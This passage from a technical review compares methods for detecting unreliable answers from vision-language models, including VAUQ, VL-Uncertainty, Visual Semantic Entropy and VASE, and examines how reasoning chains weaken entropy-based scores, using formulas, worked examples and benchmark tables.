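The difference between the entropies is the image-information score:

image information = entropy with the key regions hidden − entropy with the full image

VAUQ score = entropy with the full image − α × image information

The weight α sets how much the score depends on the rise in entropy when the key regions of the image are hidden. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.20 nats with the full image, and hiding the key regions raises the first to 0.25 and the second to 1.00. With α at 0.6, the first answer scores 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.17 and the second 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.80 = −0.28. The two answers would be equally reliable by token entropy alone, but VAUQ ranks the first as more doubtful because hiding the evidence barely changed its entropy.

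*Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty* describes a similar method. It also removes the visual evidence that a question depends on, but compares the whole distribution of output tokens before and after. If the distribution hardly changes, the method treats the answer as unreliable. On an adversarial set of questions that need outside knowledge, comparing only the first token was about as effective as existing probability-based methods.

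Comparing whole distributions can detect changes that comparing entropies misses. Suppose a model gives "camel" a probability of 0.9 and "giraffe" 0.1 when the long-necked camel is visible, and the reverse when it is hidden. The image has changed the answer, but the entropy is 0.33 nats both times, so VAUQ's image-information score would be zero even though the answer is correct and based on the image. This should happen most often with questions that have a strong expected answer, like those in ViLP.

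VAUQ nevertheless improved the results on ViLP. Its AUROC was 0.770 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.641 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.637 and 0.520 for semantic entropy. For InternVL3.5-8B it was only 0.01 ahead. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B it took 2.2 seconds per question, about a sixth of the time that semantic entropy needed. The breakdown by type of image shows where the improvement comes from:

| AUROC on ViLP | LLaVA, ordinary | LLaVA, counterfactual | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, counterfactual |
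|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Image information | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On counterfactual images, image information works better alone than combined with entropy, and on ordinary images it adds almost nothing. Combining them is a compromise for when the kind of image isn't known in advance. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that also includes edited images, VAUQ beat semantic entropy by 0.027 with LLaVA and by 0.003 with Qwen.

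The choice of regions to hide has a fairly small effect on VAUQ's results. On a dataset in which people had marked the relevant part of each image, VAUQ with LLaVA scored 0.786 when it hid that part, 0.778 when it hid the regions with the most attention, 0.752 when it hid the whole image and 0.733 when it hid random regions. Attention sometimes misses relevant regions, particularly when an image contains several prominent objects.

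Park and colleagues describe VAUQ as training-free, but it still needs some labelled questions, because they used a validation set to choose α and the share of the image to hide for each model and dataset. The best α ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. In one test, settings chosen on MM-Vet transferred well to CVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about visual perception. VAUQ reached 0.723 on CVBench with those settings, compared with 0.732 with settings chosen on CVBench itself. The method also needs access to the model's attention, so it can't run on closed commercial models.

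Wang and colleagues used the ViLP settings unchanged on the VizWiz photographs. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VAUQ detected poor photographs only slightly better than token entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.78. With Gemma 4 12B, the gain was larger, from 0.79 to 0.87, but hiding random regions already gave 0.85. BICR, a trained alternative, learns to give a correct answer more confidence with the real image than with a black one. Its AUROC on poor photographs was 0.90 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.53, barely above chance, with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

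All these methods test whether an answer depends on the image, not whether the model read the image correctly. An answer drawn from general knowledge can be right even if hiding the image doesn't change it. And if a model mistakes a bag for a pouch because of its shape, hiding the bag removes the reason for the answer, so the entropy rises just as it would if the model had identified the bag correctly. VAUQ then treats the wrong answer as well supported by the image.

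## Changing the image or the question between samples

When a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer, drawing more samples rarely produces a different one, but slightly altering the image may make other answers more likely. Suppose a model gives "pouch" a probability of 0.999 and "bag" 0.001. Ten noisy copies of the image are made, and in three of them the probability of "bag" rises to 0.5. If the model answers once for each copy, the chance of getting "pouch" every time falls to 12 percent.

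Researchers call a small change to the image or the wording a perturbation if it should leave the right answer unchanged. The sampled answers then come from an average of several distributions, one for each version of the input. The entropy of this average has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the versions + dependence of the answer on the version

Ordinary sampling estimates the entropy of a model's answers to one version of the input. Sampling across altered versions adds a second part, the entropy from answers changing between versions. This part is 0.69 nats if the model is certain of its answer to every version but answers "bag" for half of them and "pouch" for the rest. Methods that draw one answer per version can't separate the two parts, because answers may differ due to the altered input or the random draw.

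The added spread can be modest. Ta and colleagues tested wrong answers that came with confident image representations, and found that noise raised their semantic entropy on ViLP by an average of 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3. If one answer in ten differs in meaning from the rest, discrete semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, so a rise of 0.16 is equivalent to roughly one new differing answer for every two questions. A rise in the entropy of wrong answers improves error detection only if the entropy of right answers rises less.

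### Blurred images and reworded questions

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, altered the image and the question together. Their method has five steps:

1. The VLM answers the original question about the original image at temperature 0.1. This is the reference answer.
2. The software makes five copies of the image, blurred with radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.
3. A small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, paraphrases the question five times at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5.
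4. The software pairs the mildest blur with the lowest-temperature paraphrase, and so on up to the strongest of each. The VLM answers each pair once, at a higher temperature than in step 1.
5. A language model groups the five answers by mutual entailment, and the software computes the entropy of the groups.

The score is the discrete semantic entropy of the five answers, so only the source of the answers is new.

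Zhang and colleagues compare the blur to short-sightedness. Someone who identifies an object the same way with and without glasses is probably sure of what it is.

The method predicts that the reference answer is wrong if the score exceeds 1. Five answers can produce only seven different scores. The paper's formula does not specify the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, a three-one-one split scores 0.95 and a two-two-one split scores 1.05, so the method accepts an answer whenever at least three of the five samples agree. With logarithms to base 2, it would reject the answer whenever the samples have three or more different meanings.

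VL-Uncertainty classified more answers correctly than ordinary semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 20 percentage points. Unlike AUROC, however, this measure can improve simply because the uncertainty scores are higher. If a model gets only 25 of 100 questions right, a detector that flags every answer as wrong is correct 75 times. A perturbation that raises every score pushes more answers over a fixed cut-off, which can improve the result for a weak model even if the ranking of the answers stays the same.

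The size of the gain also depends heavily on the settings. These figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet:

| Version of the method | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 72.5% |
| Blur only | 77.1% |
| Paraphrases only | 74.3% |
| Both, with the published settings | 82.1% |
| Both, with blur radii from 0.6 to 1.0 | 74.3% |
| Both, with a 7-billion-parameter paraphrasing model | 73.4% |
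| Both, with the mildest blur paired with the highest-temperature paraphrase | 74.8% |

Changing any one of these settings removes most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues explain each drop separately. For example, they suggest that the larger paraphrasing model adds unnecessary details. But the published settings did best among dozens of variants tested on these same questions, so part of their advantage is probably due to luck.

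### Noise on the image alone

Visual Semantic Entropy, the method of Ta and colleagues, leaves the question unchanged. The model first gives its reference answer at zero temperature. The software then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to ten copies of the image, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and the model answers once for each copy at temperature 1. The scoring rule is the one from earlier that averages the distances between the sets' representative answers, p, weighted by the shares of the sets, w:

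score = Σ wⱼ × wₖ × distance(pⱼ, pₖ), summed over all j ≠ k

For the five answers about the woman's bag, suppose the distance between "a red bag" and "a red handbag" is 0.2 and the distance from either to "a wallet" is 0.9. With three sets, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is

2 × (0.12 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.9) = 0.34

The factor of 2 is there because the sum counts each pair in both orders. Grouping the "handbag" answer with the "bag" answers gives a score of 0.29 and nearly halves discrete semantic entropy.

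Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Ta and colleagues add the same strength of noise to every copy. They argue that the score should describe the original image, and that a heavily altered copy is too different from it. Weighting mild and strong alterations equally in an average would mix results from copies close to the original with results from copies that are too different.

They also tested the noise separately from the new scoring rule. With ten answers per question in both cases, these were the AUROCs on A-OKVQA:

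| Model | Semantic entropy, original image | Semantic entropy, noisy images | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

The first two columns give the clearest evidence that perturbation can help, because they use the same number of answers and the same scoring formula. Most of the total gain comes from the noise.

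The gain varies between datasets. On OK-VQA, the full method beat semantic entropy by only 0.009 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.012 for Gemma 3. On MM-Vet, the gains were 0.065 and 0.056. On ViLP, which tests whether models rely on language priors instead of the image, the score rose from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma 3. If noise reliably exposed errors caused by language priors, Gemma 3 should have gained more.

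### Whether the answers follow the image or the wording

Ta and colleagues kept the question fixed because they suspected that paraphrasing it obscures the effect of the image. To test this, they built a grid for each ViLP question, with a row for every paraphrase and a column for every noisy image. The model answered once for each cell, and software grouped all the answers by meaning.

They then computed two purities for each group. Text purity is the share of the group that comes from its most common paraphrase, and image purity is the share that comes from its most common image:

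text purity = largest number of answers from one paraphrase ÷ size of the group

image purity = largest number of answers from one noisy image ÷ size of the group

Suppose a group contains eight answers, six of them from the same paraphrase but all from different images. Its text purity is 6/8 and its image purity 1/8, so the wording evidently produced this group. Averages weighted by group size were:

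| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |

Answers followed the wording more closely than the image for all four models, though barely for Gemma 3. Purity has a lower limit that depends on the grid. If every answer falls into one group, text purity is one divided by the number of paraphrases, and image purity is one divided by the number of images. The two percentages are therefore comparable only if the grid has as many rows as columns. (In a related measurement, Ta and colleagues used eight of each.)

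The result also depends on how strong the alterations are. On A-OKVQA, the average embedding distance from the original input was 0.056 for paraphrased inputs and only 0.012 for noisy ones, so the noise should have less influence than the rewording. The grid shows that this combination of paraphrases and noise mostly measures sensitivity to wording, but a stronger blur might make changes to the image matter more.

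Sensitivity to wording can help detect errors, since a model that changes its answer when "what is she holding?" becomes "what is in her hand?" may well be guessing. But it is weaker evidence about whether the model perceived the object clearly. A paraphrase can also change what the question means. If "what is she holding?" becomes "what item is she carrying?", a bag on her shoulder becomes a correct answer, and the spread of answers rises without any error in perception.

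### Contrasting a clear image with a damaged one

Choosing how strongly to alter the image is harder with medical images. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* that a model that relies on its language prior may ignore an alteration weak enough to keep the signs of disease visible, while a strong alteration may erase the signs that the question is about.

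Their method, VASE, uses both kinds. It first estimates the distribution over meanings, P, from weakly altered images. It then estimates a second distribution, P′, from a distorted image. Answers that are just as common after the distortion probably owe little to the picture, so the method reduces their weight:

contrast = (1 + α) × P − α × P′

VASE = entropy of softmax(contrast)

The softmax raises e to the power of each value and rescales the results to sum to one. The published value of the weight α is 1. A successor, UniVRSE, also contrasts the answers to an original image with those to a weakened one.

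The long-necked camel shows how the formula behaves. For simplicity, P and P′ are here the shares of ten answers to the clear image and ten to the distorted one:

| Clear image | Distorted image | Semantic entropy, clear image | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "giraffe" | 10 "giraffe" | 0 | 0 |
| 9 "giraffe", 1 "camel" | 10 "giraffe" | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 10 "camel" | 10 "giraffe" | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 "camel" | 9 "camel", 1 "giraffe" | 0 | 0.54 |

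The method works as intended in the second row. The distortion removes the only "camel" answer, which suggests that the image supports it, and the score doubles. But in the first row, the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample for both images, and the score is zero because VASE can only amplify existing disagreement. That is lower than the score for the correct answer in the third row.

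The last row shows a side effect of the softmax. With α at 1, the contrast values lie between −1 and 2, so the ratio between two meanings' shares can't exceed about 20 to 1. When a second meaning appears among the answers to either image, the score rises from 0 to at least 0.19, and a single stray answer to the distorted image raises it to 0.54. VASE therefore depends strongly on whether there is a second meaning at all, as NumSet does.

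In an ablation by Liao and colleagues, the contrast mattered more than the alterations. Ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.865. Sampling the answers from weakly altered images lowered it to 0.863, and strong alterations lowered it to 0.857. The contrast alone raised it to 0.874, and the contrast with weak alterations raised it to 0.878. Alterations alone therefore didn't help on these medical questions, although noise alone had raised the AUROC by 0.059 on everyday photographs with Qwen2.5-VL.

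### Several scores under one pipeline

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) independently tested VASE in *HEDGE*, a software framework that computes several scores from the same stored answers. They used 451 questions about radiology images from VQA-RAD and 500 about endoscopy images from KvasirVQA-x1. The models were LLaVA-Med, Med-Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 4 to 7 billion parameters. For every question, each model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, ten at temperature 1 for the original image, and ten more for distorted copies. The distortions combined small rotations, shifts and changes of scale with colour changes and added noise.

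The software computed semantic entropy, VASE and RadFlag from these answers. RadFlag is the share of answers to the original image that differ in meaning from the low-temperature answer. Gautam and colleagues varied the prompt, the grouping method and whether the grouping model saw the question, which gave 96 comparisons between VASE and semantic entropy.

VASE had the higher AUROC in 70 of the 96 comparisons. Its AUROC was more than 0.02 higher in 34 comparisons and more than 0.02 lower in only three. The result depended strongly on the model. VASE had the higher AUROC in all 32 comparisons for Med-Gemma and 25 of 32 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 13 of 32 for LLaVA-Med.

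These comparisons give VASE twenty answers and semantic entropy ten. Gautam and colleagues also varied the number of answers for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, which allows a comparison at equal cost. With an entailment model as the judge, the AUROCs were:

| Requested answer | Semantic entropy, 2 answers | VASE, 1 + 1 | Semantic entropy, 10 answers | VASE, 5 + 5 | Semantic entropy, 20 answers | VASE, 10 + 10 |
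|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Clinical phrase | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Concise answer | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| One sentence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With only two answers, taking one from a distorted image works better. VASE then only tests whether the two agree, and the distortion makes disagreement more likely when the first answer is uncertain. With ten or twenty answers, ordinary semantic entropy does as well or better, except when the model answers in a full sentence. Much of VASE's lead in the 96 comparisons could therefore come from the extra answers, at least for Qwen2.5-VL.

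In the semantic entropy baseline, as Gautam and colleagues print the formula, each set's share is proportional to e raised to the sum of its answers' relative probabilities. If ten equally probable answers split six to four, the two sets get shares of 88 and 12 percent instead of 60 and 40. If the software follows this formula, it greatly overstates the majority's share, which may weaken semantic entropy as a baseline.

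### Why the comparisons disagree

On everyday images, other groups have found little benefit. Seifi and colleagues included VL-Uncertainty and VASE in their comparison on twelve VLMs:

| AUROC | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VL-Uncertainty, 10 samples | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
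| VASE, 5 samples | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

VL-Uncertainty gained nothing overall from blurring images and paraphrasing questions. VASE looks more efficient if it needs six model runs, the number Seifi and colleagues list for both it and five-sample semantic entropy. But if it drew five answers from each of the two kinds of image, it would need eleven runs and would only match ten-sample semantic entropy.

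VL-Uncertainty did worse than ordinary semantic entropy computed from the same sampler in VLM-UQBench, by Wang and colleagues. It also did worse than semantic entropy for three of the five models that Ta and colleagues tested on A-OKVQA.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. The unfavourable results concern VL-Uncertainty, which changes both the wording and the image. Ta and colleagues got their favourable result by adding faint noise to the image alone, which Seifi and colleagues did not test. Noise may well help while paraphrases cancel the benefit. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that blur and paraphrases together worked better than either alone, but they measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

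The tests also evaluate scores on different tasks. Seifi et al. and Ta et al. measure how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The main task in VLM-UQBench is to distinguish items with poor photographs or bad questions from clean items, and perturbation may be badly suited to that. A model that paraphrases an ambiguous question may settle on one reading and so remove the ambiguity that the score should detect. Adding blur to an already blurred photograph may also change it little.

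The choice of baseline matters just as much. For Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, noise raised semantic entropy's score to 0.761, but kernel language entropy reached 0.774 on unaltered images. Comparing ordinary samples in a better way therefore helped as much as adding noise. Kernel language entropy is not a dependable substitute, because it reached only 0.541 for LLaVA-NeXT, where semantic entropy reached 0.622. It also has the highest average in the table from Seifi and colleagues, without any perturbation.

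### When a perturbation changes the answer

Whether an alteration is harmless depends on the question as well as the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that blur preserves meaning because it neither adds nor removes objects. This holds for a large object in the foreground, but blur can hide a phone number on a distant sign, a hairline fracture or the smallest cars in a car park. Mirroring a photograph doesn't change the number of cars but reverses left and right, and a shift in hue matters only if the question is about colour.

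In their published reply to reviewers, Liao and colleagues argue that a blur radius of up to 1.4 can distort the fine detail needed to diagnose a collapsed lung. One reviewer objected that they had not validated this claim with a model's predictions or by showing the images to human readers. An assessor argued that a good image encoder should ignore weak alterations, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model relied on language.

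If the alteration does remove evidence, the score measures how easily the answer changes when the picture gets worse. Suppose a model correctly counts twelve cars in a clear photograph. Noise hides the two smallest, and the answers scatter between ten and twelve. The score is high even though the user received the right answer. Zhang and colleagues rely on this effect, explaining that mild alterations lead to correct answers and strong ones to incorrect answers, and that this fluctuation makes the uncertainty visible. It also raises the score of a right answer if the original image was clear enough and the altered ones were not.

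Fragility can still be a useful warning if fragile answers are wrong more often than robust ones. This is least likely for images that contradict expectation. Take the earlier calculation, in which the question alone favoured "giraffe" over "camel" by 99 to 1, and suppose an alteration weakens the image's influence tenfold:

| Weight of the image, before and after | Answer to the original image | Entropy before | Entropy after |
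|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, then 100 | "camel", right | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 10, then 1 | "giraffe", wrong | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The model now appears more certain of the wrong answer than of the right one. Faint noise evidently doesn't generally have this effect, since Visual Semantic Entropy improved the AUROC on ViLP. Random noise can raise or lower the odds of an answer, and adding different noise to each copy of the image makes the answers vary more. But an alteration strong enough to hide a bird's third leg would make the model more confident that the bird has two.

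Ta and colleagues tested whether their score depends on the relevant part of the image. They located the objects named in the A-OKVQA questions and answers, then added noise either only to those objects or only elsewhere. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise on the objects, 0.752 with noise around them and 0.783 with noise everywhere. They conclude that the score reflects visual ambiguity rather than instability caused by the noise. However, the same scoring rule reached 0.711 without noise for Qwen2.5-VL, so noise around the objects still produced more than half of the improvement seen with noise on them. The surroundings may have contained useful evidence, or part of the gain may come from disturbing the model in any way.

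The results with stronger noise raise the same doubt. A standard deviation of 20 worked best, but Ta and colleagues report only a slight decline as they raised it towards 500. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so noise of 500 pushes about four in five of them to one of those limits. If the score still ranks answers well at that level, it can't depend entirely on small changes that keep the image readable.

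Hiding parts of the image also gives conflicting results. When Zhang and colleagues erased a random square from each copy, the share of answers they classified correctly fell from 72.5 percent to 64.7 percent. Ta and colleagues masked between 10 and 40 percent of the image and got an AUROC of 0.793 with Qwen2.5-VL, slightly better than with noise, although this was the result for the best of several mask sizes. Neither group reports whether people could still answer the questions from the altered images. That check would separate cases where the model's answer changed although the evidence was still visible from cases where the evidence had been hidden.

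## When the model reasons before it answers

Many VLMs now write their reasoning before they answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because their developers trained them to. The answer may be a single word after a thousand tokens of reasoning. Sampling such a model ten times gives ten chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. Reasoning before answering usually makes predictive entropy worse at identifying wrong answers and majority agreement better at it.

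### The same models with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3-9B and Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters answer the same questions both directly and after an instruction to think step by step. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being told to. The questions came from OK-VQA, MathVista, MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions about images) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (photographs of cats and dogs to identify by breed). For the sampling-based scores, they drew ten samples per question at each model's recommended settings. They computed every score on the final answers alone.

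Reasoning changes a model's accuracy as well as its uncertainty scores, so the comparison needs a metric that depends little on accuracy. Welch and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio. The system rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and a curve shows the error rate on the answers that remain. Rejecting answers at random leaves the expected error rate unchanged, so the curve for random rejection is flat.

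prediction rejection ratio = area between the random line and the score's curve ÷ area between the random line and a perfect score's curve

In the five-question example used to illustrate AUROC, the answers to B and E are wrong. The error rate starts at 40 percent and moves to 25, 33, 50 and 0 percent as the system rejects E, D, C and B. These rates are 15, 7, −10 and 40 points below the random line, for a total of 52. With a perfect score, the system would reject both wrong answers first, giving rates of 25, 0, 0 and 0 percent and a total of 135. The ratio is 52/135, or 0.38. A negative ratio means the score does worse than random rejection.

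These are the ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B, using the sampling estimate of predictive entropy without length normalisation:

| Dataset and score | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, predictive entropy | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.036 |
| MathVista, majority agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA, predictive entropy | 0.515 | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| OK-VQA, majority agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
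| MMMU-Pro-Vision, predictive entropy | 0.447 | 0.315 | 0.556 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision, majority agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Pet breeds, predictive entropy | 0.645 | 0.185 | −0.057 |
| Pet breeds, majority agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

The other three models followed the same pattern. Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for predictive entropy in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. It raised the ratio for majority agreement in all 12 combinations outside pet breeds and lowered it in the four on pet breeds. Predictive entropy was the better score in every combination when the models answered directly, but majority agreement was better in 13 of the 16 when they reasoned.

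The ratio can fall even when the whole system makes fewer mistakes. On MathVista, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B's majority answers from 64.1 to 73.6 percent, but predictive entropy became worse at identifying the remaining errors. A second metric, which combines accuracy with ranking, improved even for predictive entropy because accuracy rose.

### Why the final answer looks certain

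A model's reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes its final one. The final answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, so its probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. In their example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but a model answers "3 inches" both with and without reasoning. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning converges on it, and ends up higher than when the model answers directly.

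The entropy of the final answer has two parts, much like the entropy of answers to altered images:

entropy of the final answer = average entropy once the reasoning is written + dependence of the answer on the reasoning

Predictive entropy computed on the final answers estimates only the first part, because each answer's probability is conditional on its own chain of reasoning. Suppose six of ten chains end in "3 inches" and four in "2 inches", and each chain makes its own answer 99 percent likely. The predictive entropy estimate is then about 0.01 nats, although the entropy of a six-to-four split is 0.67 nats. Majority agreement is 6/10, which reflects the split.

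Several other findings support this explanation. On MathVista, as the reasoning progressed, the probability of the eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

If reasoning raised the model's confidence by the same amount for every answer, the ranking of answers by confidence would not change. The ranking gets worse if the increase varies between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the answer appears in the reasoning. It also gets worse if most probabilities end up so close to 1 that they barely differ.

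The effect is stronger when a model answers repeatedly in one conversation. Welch and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to reason and answer again with its earlier attempts still in view. After one round, the model assigned its answers a probability close to 1. Repeated samples therefore need to come from separate conversations, or the later ones will mostly copy the first.

### Hiding the answer in the reasoning

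To test the mechanism directly, Welch and colleagues took about 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They replaced every exact mention with a placeholder, then had the model recompute the probability of the same answer. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens instead. They ran the same test on MathVista. These are the prediction rejection ratios for the probability of a single answer:

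| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning, unaltered | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer recovered nearly all of the lost performance, while hiding random tokens recovered about a fifth. This is good evidence that mentions of the answer cause much of the problem. The control could be stricter, because random tokens include many words such as "the" that carry little information. Hiding the names of other objects would test whether the effect is specific to the answer or occurs with any informative word.

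On MathVista, hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. One likely reason is that a calculation can reveal the answer without stating it, since "12 plus 3" implies 15. Hiding random tokens made the score worse than random rejection, probably because it broke the calculations. The MathVista result is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism.

### Where the pattern breaks

Pet breeds are the main exception for majority agreement. Naming a breed depends mostly on visual recognition, and reasoning can't add detail that the image encoder missed. If every chain starts from the same misreading of the image, they will all agree on the wrong breed. Welch and colleagues did not test this explanation. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy on breeds, so answering directly and using predictive entropy was better for both accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

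The exception for predictive entropy is the reasoning-trained model on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where the ratio rose from 0.447 to 0.556 and beat majority agreement. Its reasoning there averaged almost 1,900 tokens. Perhaps the questions were so hard that the model often finished reasoning without settling on an option, which would leave some real uncertainty in the final answer.

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) also supports the idea that models differ in how firmly they commit to an answer. It tested four models on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions about whether an object is in the picture. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, the answer's token entropy separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.899. The AUROC was 0.492 for the reasoning-trained version, but 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which is also reasoning-trained. On the harder HallusionBench, the reasoning-trained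 Qwen model reached 0.662. The POPE figures rest on few errors, only 34 for the reasoning-trained Qwen model and 35 for GLM.

Singal used a temperature of 0 and suggests that random sampling might make answer entropy useful again. Results from Welch and colleagues make this unlikely for the Qwen model. They sampled its answers at temperature 1, and token entropy still had a ratio below 0.1 on three of their four datasets.

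### What to expect from the other measures

Welch and colleagues did not test lexical similarity or NumSet, and they left out semantic entropy because it needs a second model to judge meaning. The mechanism suggests how these measures should behave, but the figures below are inference, not test results. They assume ten one-word final answers, each with a probability of 0.99 after its own reasoning:

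| Score on the final answers | All ten agree | Nine against one | Five against five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Semantic entropy, sampling average, each wording once | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Semantic entropy, normalised, each wording once | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, normalised, repeats counted | 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
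| NumSet | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lexical similarity | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Discrete semantic entropy, lexical similarity and NumSet should keep detecting disagreement because they use only the text of the answers. Whether semantic entropy with token probabilities does too depends on how it is estimated. The sampling average can fail in the same way as predictive entropy, while the normalised version gives the same values as discrete semantic entropy if repeated answers are counted each time.

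Tests on text-only models partly confirm these predictions. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B's direct answers with its answers after reasoning. On trivia questions, reasoning lowered the AUROC of sequence probability, which uses one response, from 0.85 to 0.65. It raised the AUROC of NumSet from 0.76 to 0.88 and of semantic entropy from 0.75 to 0.86. On the 1.7-billion-parameter version, however, sequence probability rose from 0.68 to 0.69. Ou and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra information in the reasoning text, but reasoning chains that reach different conclusions could also produce them.

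Semantic entropy did much worse in Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They drew five samples per question from reasoning-trained models. These are average AUROCs over five models and four text-only question sets:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length-normalised predictive entropy, final answers | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy, final answers | 0.59 |
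| SINdex, final answers | 0.76 |
| Contradictions between full reasoning texts | 0.60 |
| RACE, final answers and condensed reasoning | 0.79 |

SINdex resembles discrete semantic entropy, but it groups answers by their embeddings and gives less weight to groups whose answers are only loosely related. Unlike the semantic entropy in this test, it doesn't use token probabilities. The gap between the two methods could therefore come from misleading probabilities, as the mechanism predicts, or from the different ways of grouping answers.

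### Scoring the whole reasoning text

Computing the scores on the whole text instead of the final answer includes uncertainty about the reasoning, but also much irrelevant variation. A thousand tokens with an average surprise of 0.3 nats contribute 300 nats, while an even choice between two answers contributes 0.69. Length normalisation reduces the total, but it also averages the choice's contribution over all the tokens. Ten long texts will also rarely entail one another, so NumSet should often be 10 and discrete semantic entropy 2.30, even when all the conclusions agree. Lexical similarity would mostly measure shared phrasing. These are also inferences, although Wang, Su and colleagues report that grouping by meaning typically fails on long reasoning.

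Their own method, RACE, first has a trained model condense each chain to the steps that support its answer. It then combines disagreement between these summaries with disagreement between the answers. This can detect cases where the answers agree but the reasoning doesn't. In one example, three of four final answers mention New York City, but the chains behind them use different and often inaccurate reasoning.

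Token entropy over the reasoning can also indicate whether an answer is correct. In Singal's test on POPE, higher average entropy was associated with wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.647 for the reasoning-trained Qwen model and 0.759 for GLM, both higher than for the answer's entropy. But in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to reason through 2,000 questions about images and found that correct reasoning had higher average entropy throughout. In a separate sample, faulty reasoning had longer stretches of low entropy as well as more sudden jumps.

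A high average can therefore indicate a wrong answer in one setting and a right one in another, so anyone using this score first has to check on labelled questions which of the two it indicates. The choice of tokens to average also matters, and *Don't Blink* (2026) defines separate scores for the full response and the answer alone.

### The cost of sampling long reasoning

On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 1.5 tokens when answering directly and 168 when prompted to reason first. The reasoning-trained version averaged 1,373, so ten samples from it take about 13,700 tokens per question, compared with 15 for ten direct answers.

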